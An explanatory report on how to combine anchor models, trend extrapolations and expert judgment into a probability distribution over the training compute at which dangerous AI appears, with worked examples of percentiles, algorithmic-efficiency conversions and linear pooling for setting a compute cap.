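# Combining anchor models, trend extrapolation and expert judgment into one estimate of dangerous training compute

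## What a compute cap needs from a probability distribution

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy that chip for about a hundred years, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

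Regulators are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas capabilities can be observed only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler still regard compute as a crude proxy for risk, and they recommend compute thresholds mainly as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A cap is stricter because it forbids all training above the threshold. Whoever sets one needs an estimate of how much compute produces a dangerous system, which nobody has measured.

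The quantities involved differ so much that it is easier to work with their base-ten logarithms (log10). The log10 of 10^24 is 24, and each step of one on this scale is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 10^27 FLOP is two orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP. The choice of scale also affects the results. The ordinary average of 10^24 and 10^30 is about 5 × 10^29, and the smaller number has almost no influence on it. The average on the log scale is 27, which corresponds to 10^27. Uncertainty about compute is usually uncertainty about factors ("perhaps a hundred times more, perhaps a hundred times less"), and the log scale gives equal weight to increases and decreases by the same factor.

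### Onset compute, and why "dangerous" needs a definition first

The unknown quantity is the onset compute, the smallest training compute at which a specified dangerous capability appears, given the algorithms available on a stated date.

The distribution must first specify which dangerous capability it covers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it to do either of these. That makes four conditions, and the onset compute for the definition is the lowest of their four onsets. A forecaster who has only superintelligence in mind (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) will name a higher figure than one who is thinking of AI that can automate AI research, even if they agree on how much compute each requires.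 If automated research arrives at 10^26 FLOP and superintelligence at 10^29, averaging the two answers on the log scale gives 10^27.5 FLOP, which is the onset of neither capability.

Counting what a model could become after modification may also lower the onset by about an order of magnitude, compared with counting only the model as first trained. Developers improve finished models through further training and better tools, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

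The date matters because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett reports estimates of this gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so onset compute falls by between 0.5 and 1.8 orders of magnitude each year. Two estimates made three years apart could differ by several orders of magnitude for this reason alone.

### Density, cumulative probability and percentiles

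Nobody can observe onset compute in advance, so the estimate from each source (a model, an extrapolated trend or an expert) is a probability distribution, which spreads a total of 100% over the possible values. The distribution below is invented to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Onset compute (log10 FLOP) | Probability | Cumulative probability at the top of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 to 26 | 5% | 5% |
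| 26 to 28 | 15% | 20% |
| 28 to 30 | 30% | 50% |
| 30 to 32 | 25% | 75% |
| 32 to 34 | 15% | 90% |
| 34 to 36 | 10% | 100% |

The density is the probability per unit of the scale, here per order of magnitude. It is 15% between 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP, where the onset is most likely according to this source, and only 2.5% between 10^24 and 10^26. Adding up the probability up to a given level gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the onset lies at or below that level. A percentile is the level at which the cumulative probability reaches a given percentage. The 5th percentile here is 10^26 FLOP, and the median, or 50th percentile, is 10^30. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the 1st percentile is 10^24.4 (about 2.5 × 10^24) and the 10th is about 10^26.7.

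### Why the low end decides the cap

Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and models trainable below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition is a statement about onset compute. Write T for the onset and c for the cap. If T is above c, no permitted run can produce the dangerous capability. If T is at or below c, a developer can reach it without breaking the law, and the cap is too high. Hence

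chance that the cap is too high = P(T ≤ c) = F(c),

where F is the cumulative probability. Read from the table, a cap at 10^26 FLOP has a 5% chance of being too high, a cap at 10^28 has a 20% chance, and a cap at the median is a coin toss.

F(c) is better read as an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe from permitted training than as the risk itself, because someone still has to train the dangerous model under the cap and the danger has to materialise. F(c) also does not include the risk from illegal training above the cap.

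Solving the equation for the cap gives a rule for setting it. A government that will accept a 1% chance of having set the cap too high should put it at the 1st percentile, and one that will accept 10% should use the 10th. For harms on the scale that these proposals have in mind, a government seems unlikely to deliberately accept much more than 10%, so the median is of little use in setting the cap. Imagine a second source that agrees with the table from 10^30 upward but puts only 1% between 10^24 and 10^26, 9% between 10^26 and 10^28, and 40% between 10^28 and 10^30. Its median is also 10^30, but its 1st percentile is 10^26 instead of 10^24.4, so a government with a 1% tolerance would set a cap 40 times higher. Moving everything above the first source's median up by ten orders of magnitude, by contrast, would leave the 1% cap unchanged.

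The choice of cap depends on the lowest few percent of the distribution, but forecasters usually focus on the middle and may have given the bottom the least thought.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has probably published the fullest reasoning for a particular cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted by MIRI staff for the United States and China to lead, along with a commentary. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and are monitored by inspectors, while smaller runs have no oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to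 further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have public weights that nobody can recall, but a treaty can still stop large modifications to them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three thresholds.

Scher and colleagues chose an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. It is also below the level at which they expected danger with the algorithms of that time, which leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. They set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed innocuous. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it.

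In a companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how much compute is needed for superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous capability. The essay explains that scaling laws, the best-known forecasting tool, do not settle the matter. They are fitted curves that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, and it is difficult to tie that error to what a model can do in the world. The curves also hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both were improving quickly. MIRI accepts that a very low cap would forgo a great deal of value, but compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It calls its own threshold a gamble.

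The fog argument is a good reason for a low cap, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24. The choice of 10^24 seems to be based on experience that models somewhat above that level had not proved dangerous, together with a margin. In effect, MIRI judges F(10^24) to be small without saying how small.

The judgment also depends on the date. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after the essay. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years matches one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is still within the range of models that people had already built and used. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the same run matches one of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, well outside that range. The draft allows for this by letting a technical body revise the thresholds. Emergency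 changes take effect at once and expire after thirty days unless the governing council approves them.

A compute cap cannot remove the risk that the distribution places below the lowest enforceable level. A reader commenting on MIRI's essay thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, would suffice for superintelligence, and pointed out that nobody could practically enforce a ban at that level. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that inspectors could mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

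### What the other proposals rest on

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a strict cap on training compute. MIRI's cap is the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), is listed at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre are both listed at 10^27. The highest cap permits a thousand times as much compute as the lowest.

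Most of the proposals justify their thresholds only briefly. Al Ramiah and colleagues take 10^25 from existing regulatory proposals as an example of an initial ceiling, and suggest that expert panels revise it using broad capability tests and a substantial safety margin. Aguirre explains 10^27 in a footnote to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, saying that it exceeds the compute of any system trained by then and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller amount. In an older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) starts the ban at 10^24 and regulation at 10^21, calls both thresholds imperfect proxies, and provides for a yearly review. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

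The four proposals by MIRI, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, and Miotti (in the 2023 draft) set their caps by starting from the frontier of the day and adding or subtracting a margin by judgment. None derives its cap from a probability distribution over onset compute, pooled or not, and none gives a figure for the chance that its cap is too high. Heim and Koessler also frame the choice of regulatory thresholds relative to the current frontier, as one between levels above, at or below it. Experts have not settled on an alternative. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts and found them divided on what role compute thresholds should play and on how to set thresholds at all.

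Anchoring a cap to the frontier has the advantage of using the only direct evidence there is. But the frontier moves for commercial reasons, and its position does not show how close the danger is. Using a probability distribution would at least force whoever sets the cap to state the risk they are accepting.

Such a distribution is hard to build because its sources disagree widely. Published estimates of the compute needed for human-level or similarly powerful AI run from about 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computation of one human upbringing, to more than 10^40 FLOP, based on the whole of animal evolution. All four caps in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison fall in the lowest fifth of those sixteen orders of magnitude.

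When estimates differ this much, the method of combining them can change a cap as much as any single estimate does. Suppose one source gives a 10% chance that the onset lies below 10^26 FLOP and another gives 0.001%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. A government willing to accept at most a 1% chance would reject a cap at 10^26 FLOP if it used the arithmetic mean and accept it if it used the geometric mean.

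## What the sources estimate and how to put them on one scale

Combining estimates makes sense only if they describe the same quantity, which here is the training compute at which one stated capability first appears, given the algorithms of one stated date. Most published sources estimate something else. Some estimate the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy, which is probably a higher bar than dangerous AI, and many of the newer ones give a year but no amount of compute. These estimates have to be converted before they are combined, and the conversions add errors.

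### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. TAI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated, in six different ways, how much computation went into producing the brain.

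The lifetime hypothesis is based on the computation one brain performs as a child grows up, about 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds (32 years), or 10^24 FLOP. AI models of the time needed far more data than a person, so Cotra put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27. She then removed probability from amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since no company had produced transformative AI, which raised the median to about 10^28. The evolution hypothesis is based on the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 10^25 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP.

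The other four hypotheses start from the size of the model and the amount of experience it needs:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8, so bigger models need more examples. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it.

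Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Such a model might have 3 × 10^9 parameters, use 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and need an hour of play per example. The formula then gives about 6.5 × 10^10 examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020.

She assumed transformative AI would use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and split the range into short, medium and long. The genome hypothesis also uses a horizon of years, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

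| Hypothesis | Typical horizon | Median, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | not used | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | not used | 10^41 |

Cotra merged the six into one distribution with weights she chose by judgment. She then projected algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when the required compute would become affordable, according to a 2022 summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Her median date was 2052, with an 8% chance before 2030.

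These numbers are now dated. Cotra's benchmark for what developers had already tried was AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training run used the most compute of any in 2019, about 10^23 FLOP. She also had some reason to favour long horizons, because no model had yet learned anything that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. This result counts against the idea that useful long work requires training on year-long episodes, although completing a long task is not the same as learning from long experience. Cotra herself had listed several ways to avoid training on such long episodes. One was to train models on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together, which is close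 to what developers later did with reasoning models.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based their estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing a trained judge cannot tell from a human expert's. They reason that a model able to produce convincing scientific papers could do the work that goes into them.

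The scaling law has the form

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human text is partly random. The excess, L − E, measures how much the model's text differs from human text per token. A judge who reads on gathers evidence token by token, so halving the excess doubles the length of text that an ideal judge needs. Human judges are slower than an ideal one, and a slowdown factor allows for this. Once somebody has chosen how long the text must stay convincing, the scaling law gives the compute.

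In 2023 Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this method. Epoch's staff voted on the required length, which gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and on the slowdown factor, which gave a median of 53. With middle values for every input and a judge who wants odds of ten to one, the compute requirement is roughly 10^34 FLOP.

The result is very sensitive to the length. With the exponents above and the best split between N and D, the excess falls only as the 0.15th power of compute, so a text that stays convincing for ten times as long needs about three million times as much compute. The staff's range for the length covers a factor of about 100, which by itself spreads the result over about 13 orders of magnitude. An internal poll thus determines much of the width of the distribution, although the method looks more empirical than Cotra's.

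Barnett and Besiroglu offered the method as an upper bound because a model might do excellent science in a recognisably artificial style, and developers might find an approach that needs less compute than imitation. In the online discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that explains the method, one participant wrote that this kind of reasoning supports a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP and gave 10^30 to 10^35 as a central estimate. Pooling that bound as a central estimate would give a figure at least five orders of magnitude too high.

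To adjust for this, Epoch AI moved every value on the log scale to 5/7 of its former distance from 10^25 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, and the median of 10^34 worked out above becomes about 10^31.4. The stated purpose was to put more probability on lower compute, and the adjustment does that above 10^25. But the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 stays the same, because 10^25 itself does not move. The chance of an onset at or below 10^24 falls slightly, because values below 10^25 move up towards it. The correction therefore has no effect for a cap at 10^25 and works in the wrong direction for a cap at 10^24. Epoch AI also updated the distribution to account for the absence of transformative AI at around 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time.

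Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a median date of 2029, 23 years earlier than Cotra's. It has become outdated in a different way from hers, because the scaling law describes learning to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has instead come from reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

### Extrapolated trends

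A trend extrapolation fits a line through the performance of past models and continues it. The difficulty is to find a measure that does not run out, because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fitted

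score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and a is the steepness for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test thus become comparable through others that took both. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To interpret these units, they related the scale to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at some fixed rate, usually half the time. The two measures agreed well (R² = 0.85). Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

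A straight-line extrapolation depends on the date from which the line is fitted. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope to change once, they found that it rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The advance they forecast over three years would take 4.7 years at the earlier slope and 2.4 years at the later one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same acceleration, and a smaller one in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

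The measures are also reaching their limits again. METR described the 16-hour result as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In METR's November 2026 review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, turns such trends into dates. Its model estimates when AI companies will reach the effective compute (defined below) needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The group first set this requirement from METR's horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shortened the estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months and moved Kokotajlo's median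 for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regarded the method as weak. They did not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred instead to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the newest and most dramatic forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, the author with the shortest timelines had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration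 due to AI.

That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. The forecast is still the best current evidence from trends, since it uses data that the older models lack. But it is based on one estimate about one company, and it was published quickly with a warning about possible errors.

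### Expert judgment

Experts can consider factors that no model includes, but they rarely give estimates in FLOP. Surveys and forecasting panels usually ask what year something will happen or how likely it is by a given year. The 2025 survey of 166 experts on thresholds is closer to the subject, but it asked what role compute thresholds should play, not how much training compute would be dangerous.

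A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the form of the question matters. Researchers later fed the participants' forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with inputs from superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) and 65% with inputs from AI experts. When an organiser asked them directly in a survey, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. Either they did not believe the model or they had not seen what their inputs implied. A regulator who converted the model's results into compute would get a very different curve from one who converted the survey answers.

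Recent judgments that do use FLOP come mostly from developers. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports remarks by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that since June the company had recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and argued that the higher figure could miss capable models. The recommendation concerns which models deserve scrutiny and doesn't give a probability that a model of that size is dangerous.

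To use expert judgment in setting a cap on training compute, someone would have to ask experts a question that specifies the capability, the date of the algorithms and the percentiles wanted.

### Estimates of different things

| Source | What it refers to | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Transformative AI, 2020 algorithms | Distribution over compute |
| Epoch AI (Direct Approach) | Scientific writing that passes for an expert's, 2023 algorithms | Upper bound on compute, moved down |
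| Ho and colleagues | General performance on benchmarks | Capability by year |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Year |
| 2022 tournament | Transformative AI | Chance by 2070 |

No formula turns an estimate for one capability into an estimate for another, but it is possible to say in which direction the error goes. Suppose the capability of concern includes transformative AI along with lesser hazards, such as a model that greatly helps an attacker to build a weapon. The onset for this wider definition cannot be higher than the onset for transformative AI. For any cap c,

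P(hazard onset ≤ c) ≥ P(TAI onset ≤ c).

The same holds for an upper bound. If U is at least as large as the true onset T, then T is at or below c whenever U is, so P(T ≤ c) ≥ P(U ≤ c). Both mistakes therefore make a cap look safer than it is. The size of this effect is a matter of judgment, as was Epoch AI's choice of 5/7.

### Moving an old estimate to newer algorithms

Differences of date are easier to handle, through effective compute. This is a model's training compute adjusted for better algorithms, stated as what an earlier date's algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a run of C FLOP has after n years an effective compute of C × g^n. The onset moves the other way:

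onset with new algorithms = onset with old algorithms / g^n.

Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the median for 2026 is lower by a factor of 3^6, or 729, which makes it about 4 × 10^31. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the factor is 46,656 and the median is about 6 × 10^29. Cotra expected efficiency to double every two to three years. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the 2026 median would be about 6 × 10^33.

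The sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. To measure how much capability extra compute adds when algorithms stay fixed, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They credited algorithms with any improvement at the frontier that compute did not explain. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and algorithms contributed 0.297 units a year, so a year of algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

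This estimate rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. Across the families, the possible values ran from 1 to 50. Over six years, a rate of 1 leaves Cotra's median at 3 × 10^34, while a rate of 50 lowers it to 2 × 10^24, which is below the compute of DeepSeek-V3. The conversion alone therefore produces a range of ten orders of magnitude, and the rates of 3 to 60 times a year reported in *The Closing Window* do not narrow it much.

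Converting an estimate should therefore widen its distribution as well as shift it. Suppose the annual gain is uncertain by a factor of two either way, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, and that any error in the rate is the same every year. Over six years, this uncertainty adds up to 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the original distribution has a standard deviation (a measure of its width) of 3 orders of magnitude, the converted one has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.8²), or about 3.5.

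Researchers measure efficiency gains by comparing models that reached the same level of capability, so the gains are known only for levels already reached. Applying them to dangerous AI assumes that they carry over to much larger runs. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at all scales because they lacked the data to test that assumption. If large runs benefit more than small ones, the true onset has fallen further than the formula implies.

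The conversion can also be run in reverse to check the anchors. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 equals 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms at threefold annual gains and 5 × 10^30 at sixfold annual gains. Both figures exceed Cotra's lifetime median, and the higher is within a factor of about two of her short-horizon median. The medians for her medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution hypotheses are still far above both figures.

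### Turning a date into an amount of compute

Most of the newest forecasts give dates, and converting a date into training compute requires a projection of how much compute the largest training runs will use. The conversion assumes that if the capability appears in a given year, it will probably appear in one of that year's largest runs, so the size of those runs roughly indicates the compute at which the capability appears.

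As an invented example, suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10^26.5 FLOP, the largest runs triple in size each year, and algorithms also become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows ninefold, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, per year. If a forecaster's median date for onset is mid 2028, 1.5 years later, the median compute estimate is 10^(26.5 + 1.5 × 0.95), or about 10^27.9 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. A standard deviation of ten months in the forecast date becomes 0.8 orders of magnitude in the compute estimate.

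Converting a fairly confident forecast of dates into compute gives a narrow curve. The curve is too narrow, because the calculation treats the three inputs as known. If the gains were sixfold instead of threefold, the median would be 10^28.4.

Whoever does the calculation must also keep track of which algorithms the answer refers to. A legal cap counts physical FLOP, the operations that the chips perform. In the example, the run that reaches the capability in mid 2028 uses about 10^27.2 physical FLOP, because by then the algorithms are about five times better. A cap derived from the 2026 figure and left unchanged until 2028 would therefore be about five times too high.

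### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so projections of this kind start from outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rare official figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP across all stages of training. The passage, as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that "in many cases they used considerably less". Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

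The starting point of the projection was probably too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he has since guessed that this training used about half as much hardware as his estimate assumed. If the example above started from 10^26 instead of 10^26.5, the whole curve would move down by half an order of magnitude.

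The slope is a second problem. McCandlish said that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expected, because much of the recent gain came from algorithms. The 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. The larger this share, the more the conversion depends on the annual rate of algorithmic improvement, which is the least well-measured input.

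In an extreme case, the best models might stay at 10^26 FLOP for years while only the algorithms improve. If a forecaster then spread the arrival of dangerous AI over every year from 2027 to 2035, each date would convert to the same 10^26 physical FLOP. The result would show no uncertainty, even though the forecaster was still unsure when dangerous AI would arrive. In effective compute, the dates would still convert to different values, but the differences would come entirely from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

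What counts as training compute has become less clear too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend compute on generating artificial training data and on distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's output, and rules often leave this compute out. A distilled model can be far more capable than its own training run suggests, so a projection that ignores the large model behind it will put the onset too low.

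The disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's very strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, which Nesov thinks likely. Other companies may also train less efficiently. Nesov adds that danger may begin only with the largest models. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer algorithms are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26. Even so, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been legal under the two proposed caps of 10^27 FLOP, with a factor of ten to spare. A date forecast is still usable, but whoever converts it to compute should widen the curve and check the result against any compute figures developers have disclosed.

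### Three illustrative sources

The real sources can't be pooled directly because several have no published distribution over the right quantity. This report instead compares the pooling rules using three invented sources, which all refer to the same dangerous capability and to the algorithms of late 2026.

Each source is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, over x = log10 of the onset compute in FLOP. With median m and standard deviation s, its density is

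f(x) = 1 / (s√(2π)) × exp(−(x − m)² / (2s²)).

In a normal curve, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median and about 95% within two. Real estimates are often lopsided, but with normal curves anyone can check the results by hand.

- Anchor model: median 32, standard deviation 3.
- Trend extrapolation: median 28, standard deviation 0.8.
- Expert judgment: median 26.5, standard deviation 2.

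Each of the three sources has a weight of one third. The numbers are made up but not arbitrary. The anchor model's median is near Cotra's medium-horizon figure after six years of threefold gains, and its large standard deviation reflects how widely her hypotheses differ. The trend extrapolation resembles the converted date forecast above and is overly precise in the same way. The expert's median is close to the size of the largest current runs, and the expert admits to being unsure by a factor of 100 in either direction.

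A percentile of a normal curve is m + z × s, where z is −2.33 for the 1st percentile, −1.64 for the 5th and −1.28 for the 10th. The table gives percentiles as log10 FLOP, followed by the chance that the onset lies at or below each of two possible caps.

| Illustrative source | 1st percentile | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median | Chance at or below 10^24 | Chance at or below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
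| Anchor model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 32 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Trend extrapolation | 26.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 28 | 0.00003% | 0.6% |
| Expert judgment | 21.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 10.6% | 40.1% |

The order of the sources changes along the scale. The anchor model has by far the highest median, but its curve is much wider, so its 1st percentile is more than an order of magnitude below the trend extrapolation's. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it gives a risk more than ten thousand times as high as the trend extrapolation does. The curves as defined here do not yet account for what existing models have turned out to be able to do, so the expert's 40% at 10^26 FLOP may look too pessimistic given that developers have already trained models of that size.

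## Averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles

The most common way to merge several distributions is to average the probabilities they give. For the chance that onset compute is at or below 10^25 FLOP, the illustrative anchor model gives 1.0%, the trend extrapolation 0.009% and the expert 22.7%. With equal weights the average is 7.9%. Repeating this at every level of compute gives a complete distribution, which statisticians call the linear pool:

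F(x) = w₁ × F₁(x) + w₂ × F₂(x) + w₃ × F₃(x)

F₁(x) is the first source's cumulative probability at x, and the weights add up to one. Densities average the same way. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) traces the rule back at least to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone.

Sampling many times from the sources also produces the linear pool. Each draw picks one source at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then takes a value of onset compute from that source's distribution. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for disease models that simulate epidemics, which is to combine all the models' simulations into one collection.

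The procedure also shows when the linear pool is the right rule. Suppose that one source is right, nobody knows which, and each weight is the probability that the source in question is the right one. Then

P(T ≤ c) = sum over sources of P(source is right) × P(T ≤ c, if that source is right),

which is exactly the linear pool. Cotra's six hypotheses come close to this situation, since training a transformative model can't typically take both 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP, and her weighted mixture of them is a linear pool. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same case for someone who has two experts' probabilities and no idea which expert to trust.

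### Where the pool's low end comes from

The illustrative pool assigns a probability of 7.9% to values at or below 10^25 FLOP. The expert contributes 7.6 percentage points of this, the anchor model 0.3 and the trend extrapolation 0.003. The expert's share is therefore 96% at 10^25 FLOP, and it is 96% at 10^24 and 93% at 10^26.

The pool's 5th percentile is about 10^24.4 FLOP, roughly the expert's own 14th percentile. The expert has a third of the total weight, so the expert's 14% contributes nearly 5 percentage points to the pool, and the other two sources add very little at that level. In general, the pool's probability that a cap is too high is at least any one source's probability multiplied by that source's weight.

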